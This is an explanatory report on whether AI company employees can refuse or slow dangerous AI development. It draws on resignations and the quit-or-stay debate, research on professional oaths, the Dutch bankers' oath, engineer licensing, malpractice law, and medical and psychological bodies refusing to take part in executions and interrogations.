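Current Anthropic staff also supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that the more senior employees were, the more they worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Their support made it harder to dismiss the warning as coming from one disgruntled former employee who had worked there for four months, because they were senior,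 still worked at the company and had financial reasons to keep quiet.

It is hard to say what else the resignation changed. Five days later Amodei published the essay on slowing down, and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company and report safety incidents, whatever its rivals did. Altman and Elon Musk said that they shared his concerns. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that the chief executives' statements then increased. Coxon's post may have hurried those statements, but OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed voluntary slowdowns the day before Coxon resigned, and Anthropic had been asking for a way to pause since June. Neither company stopped building more powerful models. OpenAI had begun training a much stronger one on August 28.

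### Quit or stay?

Coxon's example sharpened an old argument about whether people who fear AI should work at the companies building it. Around the start of November, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", was his name for a position others held. As he defined it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, countries must do the same, and worried employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or safety.

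Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises and then attacks Alexander's argument against a campaign for every worried person to leave the leading AI companies. Alexander would most like a worldwide pause but thinks one probably won't happen. Survival may then depend on how carefully the leading companies behave. Alexander argues that they will be more careful if they employ people who understand the danger and have enough of a lead to spend time on safety, so the campaign would sacrifice the second-best plan for a slightly better chance at a pause. The economist Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead because safety measures take time and money. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, less cautious companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

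Mowshowitz replied that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit while sounding the alarm clearly raise awareness. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the fallback plan, in which the careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues that this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore get there first.

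The case for staying depends largely on whether a leading company would use its lead for safety. Coxon had worked inside two of the leaders and thought neither was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who stayed, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company with rivals close behind may never feel that it has time to spare. The case for staying also varies by job. A safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less committed, or not replaced at all. A pretraining engineer probably has a better claim that quitting helps, because it takes some skill away from the race.

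Quitting doesn't reliably bring publicity either. Sharma's resignation caused what Newton calls a "minor stir", while Coxon's reached tens of millions of people. A researcher can't know beforehand how much attention a resignation will get, and the hundredth letter would surely get less than the first few. Coxon's case also suggests that those who quit and those who stay need each other, since the colleagues who stayed made the warning more credible.

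In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving suggests that a company could stop training frontier models for a limited time, move its staff to safety and product work, and invite others to join. If none did, it would resume training, having lost only the time the pause lasted. Unlike in an assurance contract, one company would act before the others committed. Irving thinks that getting companies to agree on conditions first isn't necessarily easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.

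In a reply to Buterin that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander wrote that if governments won't agree on a pause, the next best thing would be for the most safety-minded companies to negotiate one among themselves. So both sides would welcome a joint pause, but they disagree about what an employee should do while there isn't one.

### When employers gave way

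Employees have had more success when they asked for something specific that their employer could grant cheaply.

| Request | Could the employer grant it alone? | Main cost to the employer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: leave Project Maven and never build technology for war (2018) | Yes | One small contract, and some future ones | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons until 2025 |
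| Google and OpenAI: refuse the Pentagon's demands (February 2026) | Yes | Military business and the government's goodwill | OpenAI made a deal within days |
| Google: refuse classified work (April 2026) | Yes | The same | Google made a deal soon afterwards |
| *Pacing the Frontier*: international tools for pacing AI (July 2026) | No | Almost none for endorsing it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

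A smaller dispute at OpenAI in 2026 fits the same pattern. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers openly criticised. Curi also reports that staff say they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Brockman saved money by giving way, and the bills probably won't cost OpenAI much. The company also already had other reasons to move in the direction staff wanted. A spokesperson said that its policy positions followed from what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash and trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable.

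Employers also listen to people they can't easily replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The 2023 letter by OpenAI's staff worked in a similar way, because so many of them threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Google letter of April 2026 contained no such threat, and the company had little reason to think that 600 people would leave over it.

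None of these employers agreed to stop developing more capable AI. Stopping would cost them far more than a contract or a donation, and so far no letter has included the number of people who would stop work if the employer refused.

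## Do professional oaths change what people do?

People who take a professional oath promise something about their own work, whereas people who sign an open letter mostly ask others to act. Experiments show that some oaths make people slightly more honest when small sums of money are at stake. No study seems to have tested whether an oath makes anyone more likely to refuse an employer's order. The Netherlands went furthest by making all its bank staff swear an oath and punishing those who broke it, but there is little evidence that this changed how banks behave.

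### How an oath is meant to work

Someone who has sworn to protect the public may be quicker to notice when a task conflicts with that duty. The oath also gives them grounds to refuse, because a manager will find "I swore not to do this" harder to dismiss than "I would rather not". If colleagues have publicly sworn the same thing, each has some reason to expect the others to refuse too. In the payoff table for two researchers, this expectation raises p, A's estimate of the chance that B will refuse, and guilt about breaking the oath lowers the payoff from continuing.

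How much an oath can do depends on its wording and on what happens to people who break it.

| Oath | Main promise | Penalty attached to the oath |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic oath, ancient Greece | Keep patients from harm and never give anyone a deadly drug | None |
| Canadian engineers' Iron Ring ritual, 1925 | Never let bad workmanship or faulty material pass | None |
| Pledge backed by Joseph Rotblat, 1999 | Never use one's education for a purpose intended to harm people or the environment | None |
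| Oren Etzioni's draft for AI practitioners, 2018 | Respect privacy, consider fairness and put human concerns above technical ones | None |
| Dutch bankers' oath, 2013 | Put the customer's interests at the centre and obey laws and codes | Since 2015, a reprimand, fine or temporary ban |

The Canadian oath is the easiest to apply. An engineer whose manager wants to use cracked steel knows what the promise requires. Engineers also wear an iron ring on the little finger of their working hand, which reminds them and their colleagues of the promise. Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project, wanted all scientists to take an oath, but the pledge he backed covers only work intended to do harm. Hardly anyone at an AI company intends harm, so most could sign it without changing what they do.

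Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, adapted a modern version of the Hippocratic oath. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* called on groups in the field to agree on basics such as "don't make AI that kills people". Newer proposals are no closer to a promise to stop. Time's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and meant "not to slow engineers down, but to guide them". *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (Drake, 2026) describes work at Oxford on an oath modelled on the Hippocratic one. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* commits signers of the letter to "the dignity and worth of every natural human person", and the university plans to let people formally swear the oath later. *The Oath of Researchers and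 Developers* (Gams, 2025) tries to avoid vagueness by adding concrete examples of ethical dilemmas.

Medicine's long tradition of oaths hasn't reliably stopped doctors from doing harm with an institution's backing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners and that the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. It also notes that most medical schools no longer make graduates recite the Hippocratic oath.

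### Experiments with honesty oaths

In the largest experiment, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2025), 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths, which 44 researchers had proposed and selected, and others took none. Ten of the oaths clearly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best one cut evasion almost in half, so evasion without an oath was only a little above 17 percent. The other 11 oaths had no clear effect. A committee drafting an oath for AI researchers would need to test it, because even experts can't reliably pick wording that works.

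IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) notes that earlier studies had mixed results. One of the best known was based on fabricated data. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Car insurance customers who signed at the top supposedly admitted to driving about 10 percent more miles. In 2020 the same researchers and two others failed to reproduce the effect in the laboratory. The next year outside analysts showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* lists other studies of honesty prompts, including one in Guatemala that found no effect.

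Swearing to tell the truth takes more deliberate commitment than signing a form. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Truth-telling under Oath*, asked people to take a solemn oath before they entered the laboratory, then gave them chances to earn money by lying. In the version published later, the oath halved lying when the instructions called a false statement a lie, but had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide, so the oath probably made them think about their duty. Neutral wording might well weaken an AI researcher's oath too, for example if managers described a dangerous training run as a routine upgrade.

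Another experiment by the same group is closer to the problem AI researchers face. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2015), players could exchange messages before a game in which they would do best by coordinating. When all the players had first signed an oath to tell the truth, they coordinated nearly 50 percent more often. Senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. Researchers need this honesty and trust in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need to resist the temptation to break their word.

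Only one of these experiments involved software developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 students and 105 professionals to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a company and to make 11 decisions, such as whether to take sensitive data home on a personal hard drive. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, for students or professionals.

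But the groups were too small to detect an effect like the one in the tax game. In a situation about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the same option, compared with 59 percent of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, chance could plausibly explain any difference below about 20 points. Participants also only read the code, which is a weaker commitment than swearing to follow it.

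A real scandal may have influenced the students more than the code did. Nineteen students mentioned that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and none of them was willing to write similar software. Students who didn't mention the case were more likely to be willing. Those who mentioned Volkswagen may already have cared more about ethics, but the result gives some support to Gams's idea of building examples into an oath.

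### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the 2008 financial crisis, Dutch politicians and bankers wanted to restore public trust in banks. The law has required senior executives to swear an oath since 2013, and in 2015 the government extended the duty to nearly everyone who worked for a Dutch bank, including contractors doing essential work. The oath now covers about 69,000 people. They promise, among other things, to keep secrets, be open to scrutiny and recognise their responsibility to society, according to *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021), a report from the Dutch banking association (NVB).

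The law also required an independent body to discipline staff who broke the rules attached to the oath. The banks set up a foundation, the Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, whose general director investigated reports and could drop a case, settle it or take it to a disciplinary committee. Staff could report one another for up to five years after a breach, according to NVB's *Q&A tuchtrecht medewerkers*.

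The foundation's board commissioned an evaluation, *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024). By the end of 2023, the foundation had received 1,296 reports and its committee had issued 214 rulings, 76 of them about employees who had copied customers' signatures. Excluding those, Herregodts and colleagues found 141 published rulings, a few more than the foundation's annual reports implied. The committee upheld the complaint at least partly in 131 of these, and in 101 it banned the person from working in banking for between two weeks and three years.

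Most of the cases involved obvious wrongdoing. In 42 of the 141 rulings, the employee had looked at customers' accounts without a business reason. NL Times' *Gambling, ethics issues prompt three dismissals over Banker's Oath violations* (2017) describes an employee who befriended an 85-year-old customer with mild dementia, took €4,750 from her account and gambled it away. A bank would dismiss someone for that with or without an oath. The ban's main extra effect was to stop the person from moving to another bank. In 114 of the 141 cases, the employee had already left the bank where they broke the rules.

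The committee's chair told Herregodts and colleagues that the system was meant to examine whether bankers put the customer's interests or the bank's first, but that it almost never received such cases. This was largely because the banks supplied the cases. Customers and other outsiders made 905 of the reports, but 95 percent of the complaints that reached the committee came from banks. One large bank made 215 reports and another made five. The disciplinary body had particular trouble with senior executives. In 2022 it regretted that it couldn't judge whether the former leaders of ING, one of the country's largest banks, had broken the oath, according to a question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

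There is little evidence that the oath changed behaviour. *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews.nl, 2016) reports a study which found that two thirds of the financial staff who swore it didn't feel bound by it. Public trust in Dutch banks rose from 26 percent in 2014 to 59 percent in 2024, but Herregodts and colleagues couldn't tell how much the disciplinary system had contributed, since governments had also tightened banking rules and supervision. They found that banks rarely changed their internal processes after a ruling. Bank staff who answered a survey were fairly positive about the system, which seemed to remind them of their responsibilities, but they knew little about its rulings.

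The foundation announced on September 25, 2026 that it was giving up because banks were blocking every improvement (Nieuws.nl's *Stichting achter tuchtrecht voor banken stopt*, 2026). The banking association replied that banks could develop the disciplinary system themselves (Nieuws.nl's *Banken kunnen tuchtrecht zelf ontwikkelen, vindt NVB*, 2026). Eelco Heinen, who had asked as a member of parliament how the system could be strengthened (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Heinen (VVD) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2022), was finance minister by 2026. He regretted the foundation's decision, but his ministry would not create an independent replacement (Nieuws.nl's *Heinen komt niet met eigen alternatief voor tuchtrecht banken*, 2026). The campaign group HRIF.EU thinks the oath was meant to test the moral decisions of top bankers and lost that purpose once the government extended it to all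 staff (*Het bancaire tuchtrecht kan opgeheven*, 2026).

A similar system for AI companies would probably have the same weakness. If companies chose which cases to report, a tribunal would hear many complaints about leaked documents and few about executives who released a model too early. Copying the bankers' promise to keep secrets would be especially risky. OpenAI has already fired employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and a company could use a secrecy clause to get someone who warned the public banned from the industry. An oath for AI staff would need an explicit exception for reporting danger.

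### From small lies to dangerous models

In the laboratory experiments, everyone knew what keeping the oath required. AI researchers can agree that they should prevent harm and still disagree about how. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger shared his fears but stayed. Both could sincerely swear to protect humanity and believe they were keeping their word.

People in the tax game also gave up only small sums by being honest, whereas an engineer who refuses an order may lose millions of dollars in shares. They took the oath shortly before they had the chance to cheat, but an AI engineer who swore one at graduation might not face a serious test of it for ten years. An employer or professional society could ask people to renew the oath before each large training run, but if this happened often, people might start agreeing to it without thinking.

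The experiments offer more support for a narrower oath about honesty. Researchers could swear never to falsify a safety test, hide a dangerous result from colleagues or mislead an outside evaluator. People who disagree about whether to slow AI development could all take this oath, and they would usually know when they were breaking it. It wouldn't slow development directly, but it would make it less likely that a company would continue only because nobody had told the truth about a model.

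### Who carries the burden?

Conscientious people lose the most from an oath. They may give up a promotion or a job to keep their word, while a colleague who treats the oath as a formality takes their place. The company can advertise its ethical workforce without changing its plans. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suggested that codes of ethics are popular partly because they help organisations appear ethical.

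The Dutch signature cases show how this can happen. The disciplinary committee imposed bans after upholding complaints against staff who had copied signatures. In March 2020 the general director dropped five cases against managers in the same affair, because they hadn't been personally involved enough. That may have been fair to each manager, but the people who carried out a widespread practice were punished more than the people who supervised it, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

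Defenders of oaths can reply that employees already carry this burden. An engineer who objects to an order without an oath takes the same risk and has less to cite in support. Better design could also remove part of the unfairness. Executives could swear the same oath, and companies could promise in writing not to punish anyone who refused work because of it. The general director told Herregodts and colleagues that it was worth considering disciplining banks as well as individuals, since in the biggest cases many things go wrong and nobody can single out one person as responsible. The Dutch disciplinary system for insurers already applies to companies. Unless AI companies have some duty of this kind, requiring an oath would mostly amount to asking their staff to be braver.

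### Swearing alone or together

Most oaths bind each person as soon as they swear, whatever their colleagues do. An oath could instead work like a conditional pledge, taking effect only once a set number of people had sworn it.

With the payoffs in the table, a conditional oath can work with less guilt than an unconditional one. Suppose that guilt over breaking an oath lowers researcher A's payoff by g, and that T is 5, so A is tempted to continue even if B refuses. Under an unconditional oath, if B continues, A gets 0 by refusing and 3 − g by continuing, so A will refuse only if g exceeds 3. If the oath takes effect only when both have sworn, it never requires A to refuse when B has promised nothing. If A expects B to keep the promise, refusing gives 4 and continuing gives 5 − g, so A will refuse if g exceeds 1. A still needs to trust B, because if B breaks the oath, A again gets 0 by refusing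 and 3 − g by continuing.

A conditional oath might therefore help with the problem seen in the Free State Project, where many signers never moved after the trigger. Even a small effect on each person could matter near a threshold. If 100 people each have an even chance of taking part, the chance that at least 60 do is about 3 percent. If an oath raised each person's chance by 8.5 percentage points, the largest gain in the tax game, that chance would rise to about 42 percent. But nobody has shown that an oath that makes people more honest about small sums would also make them more willing to give up a job, and the effect could easily be much smaller.

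An unconditional oath makes more sense for promises that are useful even if only one person keeps them. A single evaluator who refuses to falsify a test can keep a false result out of a safety report.

Organisers could also use an oath before anyone promised to stop work. The May 2026 plan for a walkout pledge would begin with a survey of staff at the frontier companies. Respondents could first swear to answer truthfully, then say whether they would stop work if, for example, 500 colleagues did. They could take that oath whatever they thought about AI, and the coordination experiment suggests that it would make colleagues more likely to believe their answers.

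## Could licences and enforceable codes let AI engineers refuse work?

Engineers who keep an oath can be undercut by colleagues who don't. A licence could protect them better, because an engineer who refused an order could point out that every other licensed engineer would have to refuse too. But this works only if the law reserves the work for licence holders and someone punishes those who break the rules. Few American software engineers have worked under such a system. When medical bodies tried to use their rules to keep doctors out of executions, courts and legislatures mostly sided with the government.

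### How American engineers get and lose a licence

Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. Candidates usually start by earning a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme and taking an exam on engineering fundamentals. They then work for about four years, normally under a licensed engineer, and take a second exam in a particular field, such as civil or electrical engineering. Those who pass can become professional engineers, or PEs.

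A PE approves plans by adding a personal seal and signature, and officials won't accept plans for a bridge or a large building without them. Whoever seals a design agrees in advance to take responsibility for everyone's work on it, which partly solves the problem of many hands. After two suspended walkways fell in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and of the project engineer. For less serious misconduct, a board can reprimand, fine or suspend a PE.

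Most American engineers work outside this system, and by a common estimate about four in five have no licence. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence, on the theory that the company will answer for any defects. An engineer needs a licence to design a multi-storey car park, but usually not to design a car's brakes. Under the present rules, most staff at an AI company don't need one either.

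Legislatures can narrow the exemption. In September 2018, excess gas pressure caused explosions and fires north of Boston that killed one person. Federal investigators found that no PE had approved the gas company's plans for the work, and they recommended that states end the exemption for gas utilities. Massachusetts passed a law doing so that year.

### The price of refusing and the price of complying

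A licence can make it riskier for engineers to obey an order that breaks the profession's code, and safer to refuse. Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million in unvested shares if dismissed for refusing, and $10 million in future pay if stripped of the licence for complying. If the company always dismisses people who refuse, complying costs less on average unless the chance of losing the licence is above 30 percent. But a company has less reason to dismiss someone if every possible replacement must follow the same rule. If the chance of dismissal fell to 10 percent, refusing would cost $300,000 on average, and complying would cost as much if the chance of losing the licence were only 3 percent.

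Professional boards rarely punish people. About 0.5 percent of US physicians face board discipline each year, and 0.1 percent face severe action such as suspension, according to *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* Most physicians do nothing that warrants discipline, so these figures don't show how many wrongdoers escape it. Still, an engineer whose employer wants something done next week might reasonably see board discipline as a distant threat.

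The company can also look for a more compliant licence holder. Suppose it employs 20 people who could approve a training run, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is about 12 percent, so the company would find a willing signer about 88 percent of the time. To prevent this, the rules would have to attach a consequence to the first refusal, such as sending the dispute to the board.

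A badly designed licence could even weaken employees' bargaining position. If engineers needed a licence to work as independent consultants but not to work inside a company, unlicensed staff who threatened to leave would have fewer options.

### Texas, the ACM and an exam that few people took

Texas was the first state to try licensing software engineers. State law already restricted who could offer engineering services or use the word "engineer". Because so many programmers described their work as software engineering, the state board feared the restrictions would burden business. In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering and set criteria for licensing software engineers. There was no software exam yet, so the board relied on applicants' education, experience and references.

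The ACM, the professional society whose code made no measurable difference in the experiment with software developers, opposed licensing. It withdrew from work on a Texas exam, and in 2000 its council left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The council doubted that the PE system suited software. It also feared that licences would reassure the public that engineers knew how to make software safe when they didn't. Some of the experts it consulted had hoped licensing would help the field mature, but the council thought the likely harm was greater. Other sceptics pointed out that company employees, who wouldn't need licences, would still write most software.

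The campaign for a national exam continued without the ACM. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) argued that licences should cover people who build critical software, such as systems for emergency dispatch and electrical grids. After ten state boards wrote in support, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) agreed to develop an exam and planned a study of what software engineers do and need to know.

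NCEES offered the exam from 2013, but only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting, and NCEES announced that it would stop offering the exam after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general fundamentals exam, which covered material many competent software engineers had never studied. But the main reason for the low turnout was probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. An engineer could spend years qualifying and gain no right that unlicensed colleagues didn't already have. We can therefore learn little from this about how a compulsory licence would work.

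In Canada the dispute has been mostly about titles. Provincial laws reserve the title "engineer" for members of the profession. Quebec's regulator took Microsoft to court for awarding the title "Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer", and a judge fined the company C$1,000 in 2004. Alberta's regulator later tried to stop technology workers from calling themselves software engineers. It lost in court in November 2023, and the province soon exempted the title. Even a victory would have done little to protect the public, because the workers could have kept writing the same software under the title "developer".

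The ACM can suspend or expel members who violate its 2018 code of ethics, which tells them to avoid harm and to report signs of danger in the systems they work on. But this gives engineers little help against an employer, because AI companies don't require ACM membership. The ACM can't stop anyone from working, and if an engineer cites the code to refuse a task, a manager can give it to someone who never joined.

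### Can malpractice law do the job instead?

Courts could hold AI developers to professional duties even if no state licensed them. In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case against a doctor, it usually asks whether competent doctors would accept what the defendant did, which leaves room for more than one approach. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), the law professor Bryan Choi proposed a similar standard for software developers, because experts disagree about how to write safe software.

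Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether the malpractice standard should also apply to AI, and notes that scholars who want AI developers to owe special duties to the public don't agree on what those duties are. Choi argues that AI differs from ordinary software because society didn't yet depend on it in the same way, and because developers of modern AI use similar enough methods that experts might come to agree on how to do the work. For now, Choi therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard where experts still disagreed, and ordinary reasonable care where they had settled on basic rules. A review in Jotwell also supports strict liability in the near term. Society has surely come to depend more on AI since 2024, so courts may have to choose between the later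 standards sooner than Choi expected.

Malpractice law would give an engineer only weak support for refusing work. A lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and the employer usually pays. The standard of care also depends on what other practitioners do. If every leading company skips a safety test, an engineer who skips it has followed accepted practice. An engineer could use the law to defend a precaution only once most of the field had adopted it. Strict liability gives executives a financial reason to listen to worried staff, but it doesn't give the staff a right to stop work.

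The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would have protected AI developers from lawsuits if they disclosed certain information, but doctors, lawyers and engineers who used their systems would still have faced the usual malpractice standards, according to VentureBeat. A doctor who relied on a faulty model could have had a heavier duty than the person who trained it.

### Licensing the engineer or approving the model

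Sharma (2025), a law professor, makes the fullest case for licensing individual AI engineers, and notes that Choi does not go that far. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, reprinted an abstract proposing that engineers should need licences to build commercial AI products, and that they should work together on technical standards for each field and police themselves. The aim is to influence design decisions before a product exists and to take some control over them away from companies. An article in Lawfare describes a full licensing system, with accredited degrees, compulsory licences, independent bodies that write codes and technical guidelines, and penalties up to the loss of a licence. NSPE thinks that people who develop or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety should meet the licensing standards for professional engineers.

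None of the main AI bills in Congress would use licences or enforceable codes to let AI engineers refuse work. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in late 2026, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime for models and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers put advanced systems through a safety evaluation before selling them, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes proposed licences for outside auditors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, explains a proposal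 to license the AI itself, in which a model would sit medical exams and work under supervision before it could treat patients within set limits.

| What needs a licence or approval | Example | What the regulator could stop | What an engineer with doubts could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Sharma's proposal | A person from working | Refuse, and warn that any substitute would risk a licence |
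| Models | MONITOR Act | A release | Give the regulator evidence |
| Auditors | House draft described by Washington Examiner | An auditor from checking companies | Give the auditor evidence |
| AI clinicians | Proposal described by Penn LDI | A model from treating patients | Give the regulator evidence |

A large advantage of model approval for anyone who wants restraint is that it applies to the whole company, so it doesn't depend on any employee being brave enough to refuse. But if it covers only release, a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. A licensed engineer could object before training begins.

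A legislature could combine project permits with professional licences, as it does for buildings. A builder applying for a permit needs plans with an engineer's seal. A company seeking approval for an AI model could likewise have to submit a safety report signed by a licensed person who would be accountable for its contents.

Licensing also depends on people doing the work. If AI systems design and run the experiments, they have no careers to lose and might not refuse. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let a federal office require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Such a requirement would keep someone in a position to refuse.

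### Doctors and executions

Since 1980 the American Medical Association (AMA) has told doctors not to take part in executions. Its rule forbids them to choose injection sites, prepare the drugs, monitor vital signs or give technical advice, but lets them certify death after someone else has declared it. The rule calls a doctor's opinion of the death penalty a personal moral decision, so doctors can follow it whether or not they support the penalty.

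The AMA could do little to doctors who ignored it. Black and Sade reported in the association's journal in 2007 that it had revoked one doctor's membership for taking part in an execution. But Alper (2009) points out in *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* that only about 20 percent of American doctors were members, and that losing membership didn't affect a doctor's right to practise. Only the state medical boards could take away a licence.

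North Carolina law required a doctor to attend executions, but in January 2007 the state's medical board warned that any doctor who did more than attend might face discipline (North Carolina Medical Board, *Capital Punishment*, 2007). Three executions stopped within three weeks, according to *Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007). In March the prison department told a court that it couldn't execute Allen Holman because no physician would risk being disciplined, and the court cancelled the execution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*). Because the threat applied to all doctors at once, the state couldn't easily find a substitute, and the doctors didn't need a pledge or a count of signers.

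The prison department sued the board on the same day. A judge blocked the policy in September 2007, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision by four votes to three in May 2009. The legislature had created the board and also required a doctor at executions, so the majority concluded that the board couldn't punish doctors for helping. The dissenting judges thought that the board had acted within its powers and that only the legislature should narrow them (Death Penalty Information Center). The legislature later narrowed those powers, and state law now says that any help with an execution "does not constitute the practice of medicine or surgery" (North Carolina General Assembly). Georgia had already passed a law protecting the licences of doctors who assist.

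American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) reported that North Carolina's medical board was the only one to adopt such a policy. Alper studied the rules in all 50 states and found that only seven death-penalty states had explicitly written the AMA's ethics guidelines into their own rules. Courts in California and Georgia had also rejected attempts to make medical boards act, and no board had ever disciplined a doctor over a lethal injection.

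The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, then tried another approach. From February 2010, anaesthesiologists who took part in a lethal injection could lose their board certificates, according to the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). Doctors don't need this certificate to hold a medical licence, but losing it would keep an anaesthesiologist from working in most hospitals, according to KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*. The North Carolina court's reasoning didn't apply to this policy because it didn't rely on power granted by a state legislature.

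States could still get round the certificate. Amnesty International USA expected the policy to have little effect on executions, because a state could stop using anaesthesiologists or change its procedure. In Maryland, nursing assistants and paramedics carried out the injections. A refusal had more force in California, where in 2006 a federal judge had required either a change of drugs or an expert to make sure that the prisoner was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to help and then withdrew, and the state called off the execution. Their licences had not been under threat, but a shared professional norm was enough to stop the execution because the court had made the state depend on someone with their skills.

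Some ethicists think that such policies go too far. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarises two ethicists' argument that private medical groups may expel members for taking part in executions, but that a certifying body shouldn't end their careers. Alper doubts that boards should punish doctors who take part to prevent pain. A state may also turn to less competent help if good doctors refuse. Black and Sade describe a Missouri doctor who had assisted at many executions and admitted sometimes confusing the names of drugs. When the state looked for others to help, nobody came forward. AI researchers who argue for staying at the leading companies similarly worry about who would replace them.

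### Psychologists and interrogation

Unlike the doctors' association, which opposed what the state was doing, the American Psychological Association helped the state. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, and two others designed the CIA's interrogation programme, which included waterboarding. The association's 2002 ethics code let psychologists follow the law or official orders when these conflicted irreconcilably with the code. In 2005 a task force, most of whose voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies, concluded that psychologists could ethically assist with national security interrogations.

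The association later hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, found that association officials had worked with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines loose, largely to stay on good terms with the department. It also found that the association had mishandled complaints in ways that protected psychologists in national security work. Several people named in the report denied colluding and sued for defamation.

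State boards were no stricter. In 2011 the Texas psychology board dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell, one of the two designers of the CIA programme, for lack of evidence. Much of the evidence in such cases is secret, so even a willing board would struggle to investigate. States that hide the names of doctors at executions create the same difficulty. Human Rights Watch recommended against these anonymity laws because they prevent the profession from policing the doctors involved.

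In August 2015 the association's council voted almost unanimously to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. A few months later the general responsible for Guantánamo withdrew psychologists from most work with detainees there. The association had no authority over the general, but military psychologists need state licences, and many state boards use the association's code. The military had little need for interrogators at Guantánamo by then, so it gave up much less by withdrawing the psychologists than it would have in 2003.

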